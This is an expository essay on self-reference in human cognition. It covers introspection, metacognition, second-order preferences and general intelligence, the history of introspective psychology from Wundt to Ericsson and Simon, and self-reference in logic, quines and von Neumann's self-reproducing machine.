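# Self-reference in human cognition: introspection, reflection on preferences and general intelligence

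## Three senses of self-reference, and two senses of general intelligence

A thought, sentence or system is self-referential when it is about itself. In human cognition, self-reference takes at least three forms. People can think about themselves as themselves, notice what is going on in their own minds, and ask whether they want to have the wants they have. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have different names for these capacities and study them in different ways. Some also hold that the capacities are central to general intelligence. That claim is hard to assess, partly because psychologists use "general intelligence" for two different things.

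One everyday case involves all three capacities. A student is working on a proof at midnight before a morning exam. After an hour, they notice that their thinking is going in circles. They suddenly remember that they are the one taking the exam. They want to quit and go to bed, and they wish they did not want to.

### Three capacities

The thought about the exam is a *first-person thought*: the student thinks about themselves as themselves, in the way the word "I" expresses. Thinking about someone who happens to be oneself is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) gives the example of a person who looks at an old photograph without realising that they are the person in it. The entry on self-consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of Oedipus, who in the Greek myth kills Laius without knowing whom he has killed.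 Oedipus knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate, but he did not know that he himself would, and his behaviour changed only when he found out.

The same could happen to the student. Suppose they have known all week that group B sits the exam at nine on Thursday, but have stayed calm because they believe they are in group A. Then they check the list and see that they are in group B. They have learned nothing new about the exam, but now they open the book. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that only thoughts a person would express with "I" lead directly to action. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever disagree. They think the cases show only that any explanation of what someone does depends on how that person thinks of the things involved, and that "I" is not special in this respect. On either view, "the exam is mine" is a different thought from "group B has an exam",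 and the definition requires only that difference.

*Introspection* is learning about one's own current or very recent mental states from the inside, without inferring them from one's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that few philosophers of mind would drop. The process must yield judgments about a mind rather than the world outside it, work only on one's own mind, and concern the present or the moment just past. Someone who learns from a mirror that they are angry has not introspected, since the same method works on other people's faces. Nor can anyone introspect yesterday's thoughts about Montaigne, though they can introspect their present memory of them. Philosophers disagree about whether introspection must also be direct, whether it must take effort, and whether it must detect a state that was already there. The last question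 matters because a student who says inwardly "I give up" may be making it true rather than finding it out.

There are two ways the student can notice that they are going in circles, and only one of them is introspection. If they look down the page and see the same substitution three times in their own handwriting, they have learned about their thinking as a tutor would. If they sense, before looking at the page, that they have tried this before, they have learned it by introspection. Most people in this situation probably do some of both, and could not say afterwards how much of each.

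*Metacognition*, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, is broader than introspection. Son and Hausman (2024), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, give examples from students. Monitoring includes confidence that one is on the right track and estimates of how long a task will take, while control includes looking something up, redoing a calculation or changing strategy. The midnight student monitors their thinking when they sense that they are going in circles, and controls it when they drop the direct argument and try a proof by contradiction. Much monitoring takes the form of feelings. The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists curiosity and the tip-of-the-tongue state before a mental task, feelings of confusion or incoherence during it, and a feeling of being right or wrong at the end.

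Accounts differ on how introspection and metacognition relate. The same encyclopedia's entry on introspection describes it as the explicit part of metacognitive monitoring, the part whose results a person can express. This fits confidence in an answer very well but a toothache less well, because noticing a toothache meets the philosophers' conditions for introspection without monitoring any thinking. Knowing that "I am bad at names" is metacognitive knowledge but not introspection, because it doesn't concern a current state. It seems safer to treat the two as overlapping than to treat one as part of the other.

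The student's wish not to want to quit is an example of *preference reflection*, which means evaluating one's own preferences and keeping, revising or rejecting them. A *first-order preference* is a preference between things or actions, such as going to bed over working on the proof. A *second-order preference* is a preference about which first-order preferences to have, and the student has one, since they would rather want to carry on. The wish may well rest on a first-order preference (they want to pass, and wanting to quit gets in the way), but it is still about a preference.

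People easily confuse this with a conflict between first-order desires, such as the student's desires to pass and to sleep. Dogs can have such conflicts too. Lee's *What is Peculiarly Characteristic of Humans*, a university teaching page, describes a dog that wants a biscuit but does not want to come indoors to get it. According to Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher whose theory of persons rests on second-order desires, the dog lacks any wish to be without its desire for the biscuit.

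Reflecting on a preference does not always lead a person to choose duty over it. The student might decide that wanting to stop is sensible at midnight, and that the wish to be rid of the want is mostly pride. This is also preference reflection, even though the student keeps the preference.

### One without another

People think in the first person all day without engaging in the other two kinds of self-reference. Someone can think "I am next to the door" without attending to any mental state. Introspection is only one of the sources of information that are necessarily about oneself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on self-consciousness also lists perception of where one is relative to other things, a mental map of one's position, autobiographical memory and the sense of where one's limbs are.

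Introspection can also occur without preference reflection. The student may notice the urge to quit and neither approve nor disapprove of it. Preference reflection can also occur without introspection, though this is less obvious. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person knows that they like Thai food because they have noticed that they sometimes drive across town to get it. If money is short, they may wish they liked it less. They are then evaluating a preference that they discovered from their behaviour, as a friend could have. Many philosophers accept that some desires are entirely unconscious, and a person who learns of such a desire from someone else can still wish they didn't have it.

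The separation has limits, though. Suppose the student reads in a survey that candidate 4471 wants to quit, and hopes candidate 4471 will come to feel differently, without knowing that the number is their own. The student takes this candidate to be a stranger, so the hope would not count as reflection on their own preferences. An introspective judgment such as "I am confused" is likewise made in the first person. Preference reflection and introspective judgment therefore both appear to need first-person thought, which can occur without either.

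Monitoring may not need even that. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on metacognition, 20-month-old infants selectively turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is. Three-year-olds allowed to skip questions in a memory task do better on the questions they accept than on those they skip, and a separate study found that children of this age skip adaptively even when they fail the standard test of understanding that people can hold false beliefs. Children this young can hardly be reasoning about their own minds. Some theorists, including Peter Carruthers, therefore refuse to call the behaviour metacognitive. They count uncertainty as metacognitive only when the creature judges that it is uncertain, and they think simple learning from rewards can explain the rest. Their opponents answer that feelings of uncertainty are enough, and cite recordings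 from animal brains in which confidence signals did not follow recent rewards. These recordings weaken the reward explanation, but they do not show that a rat thinks about itself, and most defenders of animal metacognition do not claim that it does.

### Two meanings of general intelligence

In everyday use, general intelligence means *flexible problem solving*, the ability to solve many kinds of new problems without a ready method. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, similarly define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceiving and thinking. They require novelty because practice can greatly improve performance on one task without improving performance on others. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits. Two college students reached 68 and 82 after roughly 250 hours of practice, and one of them later reached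 106. Other research that Gignac and Szodorai cite found that training people on digits did not improve their memory even for letters.

Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, emphasize adapting as the demands of a task change, and argue that ordinary intelligence tests require no adaptation. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, examine how an agent's successes are spread across tasks of increasing difficulty. Their measures, like the other definitions, apply to a single individual, so one could in principle find out how flexibly the midnight student solves problems without testing anyone else.

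The other meaning is statistical. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this tendency *g*. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers extract g from a table of such correlations by factor analysis, and in the simplest version the model is

x = λg + e

Here x is a person's score on one test, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A person has the same g on every test, but each test has its own loading λ, which measures how closely its scores follow g, and e is the part of the score specific to that test. If the e terms do not correlate with g or with each other, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, and g accounts for a share λ² of the variance in each test. With a loading of 0.7 on every test, any two tests correlate at 0.49 and g accounts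 for 49% of the variance. These figures agree with the average correlation and with the 40 to 60% of test variance that Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, attribute to g.

Variance here means variance between people, so the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, stressed that nobody can find g by examining one person. A town of people with identical minds would have no g, however clever they were.

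The model also leaves open what produces the pattern. Most researchers interpret g as a general ability that improves performance on every test. Conway and colleagues think there is no such ability. According to their process overlap theory, each test question draws on several mental processes, and no single process is common to all questions. But many questions draw on processes of attention, and this overlap is enough to make the scores correlate. Both accounts fit the correlations statistically.

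Whether g describes anything inside a person is a further question, because a pattern found between people may not hold within each of them. Some patterns hold in both cases. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, where taller people are usually heavier and a child who grows taller also gets heavier. Other patterns reverse within a person. Students with more free time may do more mathematics and more Latin than their classmates, but a student who spends longer on mathematics tonight has less time for Latin.

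Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested how far the pattern of mental abilities found across people also holds within each person. Over six months, 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties performed nine tasks of perceptual speed, working memory and memory for events on about 100 days each. The researchers compared how scores varied together from day to day within each person with how they varied together across people. The general factor was much less prominent within people, and the pattern differed from one person to the next. Gignac and Szodorai see some support for g in the same data, because working memory and memory for events still rose and fell together within people. They also concede that nine tasks of three kinds are too few to measure general intelligence well. Even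 on their reading, a result about g does not automatically describe how any individual thinks.

Introspection could be necessary for solving new problems and still have no correlation with g, if everyone introspected equally well. If people with high g turned out to be better at judging their own answers, the correlation alone would not show whether self-monitoring makes people intelligent or good attention helps with both.

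### Three questions for the evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* separates the claim that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure from the claim that one gets it by a method nobody else can use. People tend to confuse the two. Only the student can feel their own confusion, but they may still be wrong about its cause. Some self-knowledge is easy to check for accuracy. Researchers can test how well people's confidence matches whether their answers are correct, and they call this skill, adjusted for how well the person does the task, metacognitive efficiency. It is harder to check whether people are right about what they want, because there is no independent set of correct answers to compare with.

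Accurate beliefs about oneself don't guarantee better thinking or choices. Son and Hausman describe college students who knew that spacing out their study would help, intended to do it, and crammed anyway. Inaccurate beliefs can even help by some measures. For example, people who overestimate their chances in business are more likely to start one, though that may not be good for them.

Self-reference could help general intelligence without being necessary for it. The claim that it is necessary has a weak and a strong version. The weak version requires only some self-monitoring. Son and Hausman observe that if intelligent behaviour is goal-directed, a person must keep track of where they are and how far they have to go, which makes some monitoring necessary almost by definition. Critics of broad notions of metacognition object that keeping one's balance might then count as well. The strong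 version says that flexible problem solving needs introspection, first-person thought or preference reflection in the full senses given above. Someone who solved many kinds of new problems while being badly wrong about how they did it would be evidence against the part of the strong version that concerns introspection, but not against the weak version.

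## Introspection as scientific evidence, 1879 to 1984

If solving new problems depends on introspection, people should be able to learn something true about their own thinking by looking inward. Psychologists have argued about whether this is possible since the field began. They first treated introspection as their central source of evidence, then mostly abandoned it for about half a century, and later accepted some uses of it again.

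### Comte's objection

In 1830, before psychology had any laboratories, the French philosopher Auguste Comte objected to introspection as a method. He argued that a thinker cannot split in two so that one half reasons while the other watches, because the same organ would have to do both. He concluded that the method was "radically null and void", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

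Taken literally, the objection is not very convincing. Nothing obvious prevents one part of a mind from keeping track of another, and people catch their own slips of the tongue while they are still talking. A more serious worry is that introspection may change the experience being examined. Someone who stops to examine their anger has turned their attention away from whatever made them angry, so the anger they describe may differ from what they felt before.

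John Stuart Mill and William James accepted that people cannot study a thought while they are having it, and proposed looking back at it immediately afterwards. A student working on a proof, for example, could finish a line and then ask what had just gone through their mind. This leaves the thought undisturbed, but the accuracy of the report depends on memory. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought that people also notice their thoughts incidentally, while attending to something else. He conceded that this was no substitute for careful observation, and wanted to combine it with memory too.

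The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt found two faults with relying on memory to study experience. People cannot discover anything in a remembered experience that they missed the first time, and they may mix in pieces of other memories. Wundt preferred to study experiences that change little when a person attends to them. Seeing red is much the same whether or not one notes it, but attending to one's own reasoning can easily disrupt it.

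### Wundt's brief reports and Titchener's analysis

Wundt opened a laboratory at Leipzig in 1879, and historians usually date experimental psychology from that year. Observers there knew when a stimulus was coming, attended closely to it and gave a brief report. They had to be able to repeat the observation under the same conditions, and the experimenter varied those conditions to see what changed. Wundt reportedly disregarded observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials.

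The method worked best for the senses. Suppose a person lifting weights can just tell 100 grams from 102, and 200 grams from 204. The smallest noticeable increase is then a fixed fraction c of the weight, here 0.02. Gustav Fechner, who began this kind of measurement before Wundt, treated each just noticeable increase as one equal step in sensation. If I₀ is the weakest stimulus the person can feel, n steps lead to a stimulus I = I₀(1 + c)ⁿ, and therefore

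n = log(I / I₀) / log(1 + c)

Sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If the smallest noticeable increase in a weight is 2%, doubling the weight always adds about 35 noticeable steps. The 2% figure is easy to check, because the experimenter knows which weight is heavier and can count the observer's mistakes, but nobody could check in the same way whether all the steps feel equally large.

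Wundt did not think introspection could reach complicated thinking, and studied such thinking through language, myth and custom. Edward Titchener, who trained under Wundt and then moved to Cornell University, was more ambitious. He wanted to break experience down into its simplest parts, and taught observers to describe their sensations rather than the objects that caused them. To him, an observer who looked at a book and reported "a book" had made a mistake. He thought this kind of observation was at least as hard as observation in the physical sciences, and wrote a 1,600-page training manual.

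Other sciences train their observers too, but a biologist who doubts what a colleague saw through a microscope can often check with a different instrument. Only another trained observer could check a report from one of Titchener's observers.

### Imageless thought

This became a problem when two laboratories disagreed about whether all thinking consists of images and sensations. Aristotle had held that there is no thought without imagery, and Titchener broadly agreed. In the first decade of the twentieth century, psychologists at Würzburg in Germany reported otherwise. In one of their early experiments, Karl Marbe had people lift two weights and say which was heavier. The participants described various sensations, but nothing they could identify as the act of judging. Other observers at Würzburg said they had understood a sentence, or felt doubt, with no picture or word in mind.

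Wundt thought the Würzburg experiments broke the rules of good observation, since people had to think hard about unfamiliar questions and observe themselves doing it. Observers at Cornell looked for the states reported at Würzburg and found faint images or bodily feelings, such as tension in the muscles. Titchener concluded that the Würzburg observers had overlooked these images and feelings.

More introspection could not settle the dispute, because each side could explain away the other's reports. The Cornell psychologists could say that the Würzburg observers were careless. The Würzburg psychologists could say that the Cornell observers had learned to expect images, and so found them or even produced them. New observers would not have helped, because the Würzburg group had reason to distrust anyone with Cornell's training and the Cornell group had reason to ignore anyone without it. The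 Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the outcome as a "my introspection against yours" standoff. Settling the dispute required some other evidence of images, such as an effect on how well people did a task, and neither side had any. Both groups may have been right about themselves, since people differ in how readily they picture things.

### Watson's case for giving it up

In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) named imageless thought among the questions that had persuaded him something was wrong with introspective psychology. He objected that introspective psychologists blamed a failure to reproduce a result on the observer's lack of training, whereas chemists would suspect their apparatus or the purity of their materials. They also disagreed on their terms. One listed quality, extension, duration and intensity as the attributes of a visual sensation, another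 added clearness, and a third added order. Watson doubted that any psychologist could describe sensation in a way that three others of different training would accept. He predicted that unless psychologists dropped the method, they would still be arguing in two hundred years about whether sounds have "extension".

Watson also argued from his work with animals. He could study how rats learn and how birds respond to their nests and eggs without asking what, if anything, they experienced, and he saw no reason to treat people differently. He thought psychology should aim to predict and control behaviour, and should stop using words such as "consciousness", "mind" and "imagery".

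Watson's complaint about introspection applies very well to imageless thought but poorly to the study of sensory limits, where introspective psychologists did reach agreement. Most of his examples come from attempts to say what experiences are made of, where nobody could check the reports against anything else. This is a good reason to distrust reports of that kind, but only weak evidence against introspective reports in general.

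According to Green's (1997) introduction to Watson's paper, behaviourism, the school Watson founded, dominated much of North American psychology from about 1920 to 1960. Some historians think Watson gets too much credit for the decline of introspection, since Wundt and others had criticised its use earlier. Psychologists also never stopped relying on what people told them, and still recorded subjects saying "yes" or "no" and announcing solutions to problems. Perception researchers often just changed the question from whether a person saw a flash to whether the light had flashed, which the experimenter knew.

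### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

By the 1960s many psychologists were again studying what goes on in the mind between a stimulus and a response, though few wanted to go back to introspection. Some, including George Miller, thought that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the process. For example, most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if someone asks how they remembered it, they can only say that it came to them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, pointed out that nobody had offered evidence that this holds for choice, judgment or problem solving, where people readily give reasons. They reviewed other researchers' work and ran a series of small experiments.

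In one of these, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before they decide. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

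In another experiment, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs. The experimenters had chosen eight of the pairs to bring particular answers to mind later. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when naming a detergent. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

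When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had noticed the influence. For each answer, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number actually influenced, which they estimated as the extra students who gave the answer after learning the pair. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some answers far more students reported an influence than the pair could have influenced. But some of the students' own explanations may have been correct. If 20% gave the intended answer after learning the pair and 10% would have given it anyway, then about half of those who said "Tide" may have been right to say that they thought of it because their mother used it.

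Nisbett and Wilson also reinterpreted an experiment on problem solving. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Once people were stuck, Maier walked around the room and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Just under a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped no one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

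These people solved a new problem while being wrong about what had helped them, which is some evidence against the idea that flexible problem solving requires accurate introspection. But this was a single problem, and they were mistaken about one hint, not necessarily about everything else. They presumably knew what they were trying to do and which ideas had already failed.

### The comparison with outside observers

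Mistakes alone don't show that people lack *privileged access*, meaning knowledge of their own minds that an equally informed observer wouldn't have. Nisbett therefore ran an experiment with Nancy Bellows that compared people's reports about themselves with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as having excellent grades, as having spilled coffee during the interview and as having been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who hadn't read a file guessed how much such factors would influence such ratings.

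| Rating | Correlation between women's reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between women's reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The women were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were just as accurate about it, with judgments that correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were asking themselves what would plausibly influence such a judgment, not remembering how it came about, and everyone knows that good grades make people seem intelligent. A person who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may likewise be reporting why people in general enjoy parties. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation of one's own behaviour a *confabulation*. On this account, an explanation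 reached this way can still be true when the real cause is obvious.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people know what they are attending to and sensing, and know what they feel and plan better than any observer does. In their view, though, people lack access to the processes that produce these mental states. One of Maier's subjects, a psychology professor, reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees just as the solution arrived. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the image occurred and may have helped, but denied that it was the process that solved the problem.

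They also admitted some limits. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no better than the subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also could not show that people would still be wrong if interrupted during a process or taught to pay attention to it.

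### What the critics objected to

Several of the objections concern what a single person could have known. The evidence for the position effect comes from comparing many shoppers' choices, but each shopper chose only once. Some of those who picked the rightmost pair would have picked it wherever it lay, and introspection could not tell them what they would have chosen if the pairs had been arranged differently. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, made this point about all the experiments that gave different groups different conditions. It is a strong objection to treating the shoppers' answers as failures of memory. It doesn't fully excuse the shoppers, because they could have said they did not know, and nearly all said position had made no difference.

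The comparison with observers is also problematic because participants and observers can reach the same answer in different ways. A woman may remember that the grades impressed her, while an observer guesses that grades would. *Demand characteristics*, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects, add to the problem because both groups may be giving the answer that seems sensible. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises both objections and also criticises Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective.

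The figures for liking, sympathy and flexibility are harder to dismiss, because the women agreed with the observers on these judgments and both were wrong. But each correlation covers only five factors, and with so few points a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a figure close to zero. The figures also use group averages, which can hide individuals who reported accurately. Later critics who reanalysed the data with different statistics found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them.

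Critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined "mental process". If every step a person can report counts as a product rather than a process, no report could be evidence of access to a process, and their claim that people have little or no such access is true by definition.

### Ericsson and Simon on which reports to trust

Ericsson and Simon argued that psychologists had condemned very different kinds of report as introspection. They started from a model of memory that most cognitive psychologists then shared. Working memory, which they called short-term memory, holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. People can report these items directly, but they have to retrieve anything else from long-term memory, which is less reliable, or infer it.

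Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head holds in mind a 7, a carried 3, the partial product 315 and finally 765, and can say each aloud as it comes. They cannot say how they know that seven fives are thirty-five, because they recall the answer without any intermediate steps. Similarly, as practice makes a skill automatic, its intermediate steps stop passing through working memory, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

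The same idea could resolve the dispute over imageless thought. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who concluded in 1938 that "what is imageless is not thought as much as recall". Marbe's observers may have noticed nothing between lifting the weights and judging them because recognising which was heavier takes no steps that a person could notice.

The model makes different predictions for different instructions:

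- People who say aloud what is already in their mind as words should think just as they would in silence, and just as fast.
- People who have to put images into words should go through the same steps more slowly.
- People who have to give reasons, or report things they would not otherwise have noticed, must do extra thinking, which can change how they do the task.

Ericsson and Simon found support for all three in earlier experiments. In a 1973 study, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Seven people who thought aloud while searching for proofs in logic explored much the same paths as 64 people who worked silently. But giving a reason for every move changed how people solved a puzzle with disks and pegs, and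 helped them.

This evidence is good but not overwhelming. The two groups of logic students worked at different universities, and seven people are too few to reveal a small difference. In one of Ericsson's own experiments, with a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud made more moves on the first few problems than people who worked silently. The silent group seems to have planned further ahead. The procedures differed in other ways, so talking may not have been the cause.

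Other studies tested whether people's reports match what they do. In a card-sorting experiment, Dulany and O'Connell had people say on each trial where they were going to put the card. Over 34,408 trials, people put it somewhere else only 11 times. These reports of intention were very accurate, but they don't show where the intentions came from.

Ericsson and Simon thought that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects had been asked the wrong kind of question. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson described, people who took a fake pill that they believed caused trembling and palpitations tolerated four times as much electric current as others. The experimenter then told them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why they supposed that was. One typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and perhaps got used to shocks. Ericsson and Simon argued that a question like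 this invites speculation and may not prompt people to consult their memory. In other studies, researchers asked people how they would have reacted to a story if a passage had been missing, which nobody could remember because it never happened. Ericsson and Simon also thought that in most of the studies too much time passed before the questions, though Nisbett and Wilson said that they often asked within seconds.

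Maier's experiment only partly fits the model. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, while those who said it came in a single step did not, as one would expect if the hint never stayed long in their working memory. But this doesn't explain why people credited the useless hint, so some version of Nisbett and Wilson's account still seems necessary.

### Common ground by 1984

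By 1984, when Ericsson and Simon expanded their argument into a book, *Protocol Analysis*, the two sides agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson said people can know such things as what they are attending to and the intermediate results of their thinking, which are the contents of working memory in Ericsson and Simon's model. Both sides accepted that people cannot observe rapid or automatic processes such as recognising a face, and that when people explain why they did something, they often infer the answer and can't tell that they are doing so.

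Ericsson and Simon thought that a sequence of intermediate results is good evidence of how a person solved a problem, because only some processes could have produced it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that the results were never the process, however many a person could list. This disagreement is partly about words. Both pairs could agree that the person who said "315" before reaching 765 had reported something true that an observer would have had to guess.

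The psychologist Russell Hurlburt thought that both sides had claimed too much. In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* (1990), he pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed only some kinds of thinking and then drawn conclusions about all of it. He gave people beepers that sounded during their day and trained them to describe what was in their mind at that moment without explaining it. Some took as long as half an hour to describe a single second, and many reported pictures and words at the same time. Thinking aloud produces one word at a time, so this evidence suggests that it misses a good deal of what people experience, even if what they say is true.

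Thinking aloud also does not show that people need introspection to solve problems. Someone who holds 315 in mind is thinking about a number, and is thinking about their own thinking only if they notice that they are holding it. In the 1973 experiment, people who worked silently solved as many problems as those who reported their thoughts. In 1984 it was still unsettled whether people can ever explain their own choices better than an observer could. Researchers took up the question again starting in 2005, first by secretly swapping the option a person had chosen and, in 2025, by testing people's reports of how they chose.

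## Self-reference in logic, in the word "I" and in memory, from 1931

While most psychologists were avoiding introspection, people in other fields studied forms of self-reference that can be checked without it. Logicians worked out how a sentence can be about itself, and philosophers asked what the word "I" adds to a thought. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people remember words better after judging whether the words describe them. These are different things that share a name. Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known attempt to connect them, arguing that a self-referring loop like those in logic is what makes a mind.

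### How a sentence can be about itself

"This sentence is false" is true if it is false, and false if it is true. Some philosophers tried to escape the contradiction by denying that the words "this sentence" refer to anything. Replacing those words with a quotation of the sentence they are meant to refer to gives "'This sentence is false' is false", which is about the shorter sentence inside it and not about itself. Replacing the words again only adds another layer. No sentence can contain a full quotation of itself, because a sentence is always longer than any quotation inside it.

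The American logician W. V. Quine avoided the nesting by quoting only half of the sentence. In slightly simpler words than Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, used, his example is:

> "Makes a false sentence when written after its own quotation" makes a false sentence when written after its own quotation.

The subject of the sentence above is a phrase of ten words, which is not itself a sentence. The other half describes writing that phrase once inside quotation marks and then again without them. Doing this produces the same sentence, word for word. The sentence is therefore about itself, although it doesn't contain the word "this" and quotes only part of itself.

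Quine's sentence is also true if and only if it is false. He blamed the contradiction on the way people use words like "true", not on self-reference. "This sentence has five words", for example, is about itself and is true. Following Bertrand Russell and Alfred Tarski, he suggested attaching numbers to words such as "true" and "false", and applying each one only to sentences whose own truth words have lower numbers. His sentence then becomes false, not contradictory. He admitted that this is an artificial way to talk.

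### Gödel's construction

Kurt Gödel had already used the same device in arithmetic in 1931. By then mathematicians had written out axioms and mechanical rules of proof that seemed to cover all of mathematics, and it was natural to hope that these could settle every question about whole numbers. Gödel, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, proved that they cannot. His key sentence is much like Quine's with "a sentence that cannot be proved" in place of "a false sentence", but it is purely about numbers. In outline, he built it like this:

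1. Give every formula a number. In Gödel's code the sign 0 has the number 1, and the sign S, which means "the number after", has the number 3. The expression S0, which stands for one, gets 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and SS0, which stands for two, gets 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1,080. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can work backwards from 1,080 to SS0. Questions about which formulas one can prove then become questions about numbers.
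2. Make a list of all the formulas with one gap, such as "x is even", and fill the gap in each with its own place on the list. If "x is even" is in place 12, the result is "12 is even".
3. Write the formula "filling the gap in formula x with x gives a sentence that cannot be proved". It has one gap too, so it is somewhere on the list. Call its place q.
4. Fill the gap in formula q with q. The resulting sentence, G, is true exactly when the sentence one gets by filling formula q with q cannot be proved. That sentence is G.

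Suppose the system proves only truths. If it proved G, G would be true, and so the system could not prove it after all. If it proved the negation of G, G would be provable too, and the system would contradict itself. It can therefore prove neither, and since G cannot be proved, G is true.

Gödel insisted that there is nothing circular about this. His sentence is about the result of one definite substitution, and only afterwards, "in some way by accident", does that result turn out to be the sentence itself. The same method works for any property that the system can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* shows how to construct, for any such property A, a sentence D for which the system proves

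D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

where ⌜D⌝ is the number of D. In the usual ways of numbering formulas, a sentence can't contain its own number, just as it can't contain its own full quotation. D contains the number of a template and a description of how to fill it in.

### Programs and machines that copy themselves

Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own text. Arbital's *Diagonal lemma* calls this "quining", after Quine. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

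`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The text between the quotation marks is a template, and %r marks its gap. The rest of the line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output is the program, character for character. (Python needs two percent signs in the template to print one.)

John von Neumann had applied the idea to physical machines in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need its own blueprint. But if the blueprint is part of the machine, it seems to need a smaller drawing of itself, which includes another, and so on forever.

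Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among spare parts. It has a builder, which makes whatever a blueprint describes, a copier, which duplicates any blueprint without following it, and a controller. Von Neumann put inside the machine a blueprint that describes these three parts but not itself. The controller first has the builder follow the blueprint, which produces a new builder, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the blueprint, puts the duplicate inside the new machine and releases it. The new machine is exactly like the original. *From Idea to Reality* identifies this double use of the blueprint, once as instructions and once as something to copy, as what stops the regress. Umberto Pesavento later built a working version as a pattern in a grid of cells, which he describes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

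Von Neumann compared the blueprint to a gene five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA. He thought, though, that real genes contain only general cues, not a full description. If the blueprint also includes plans for another device F, the machine makes an F each time it reproduces. A random change in the plans for F is inherited, while a change in the plans for D usually leaves the machine unable to reproduce.

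The constructions show that self-representation does not require an endless series of pictures, each inside another, as people had long worried it would for minds. Self-description is simple enough for a single line of code, and it does not require the kind of thinking people do when they think about themselves.

### Why "I" differs from a name

Von Neumann's machine contains a complete description of its working parts, but it cannot recognise that the description is of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats a speaker's use of "I" separately from sentences that refer to themselves.

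In the 1960s the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda showed how a person can know all about someone without realising that they are the same person. John Perry retells one of his examples in *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023). A soldier, Elwood Fritchey, performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory through an injury. Fritchey could read every report about the hero, and even become the leading expert on him, without realising that he himself is the hero. Castañeda concluded that "Fritchey believes that he himself is a hero" and "Fritchey believes that Fritchey is a hero" report different beliefs, and that no name or description can replace "he himself".

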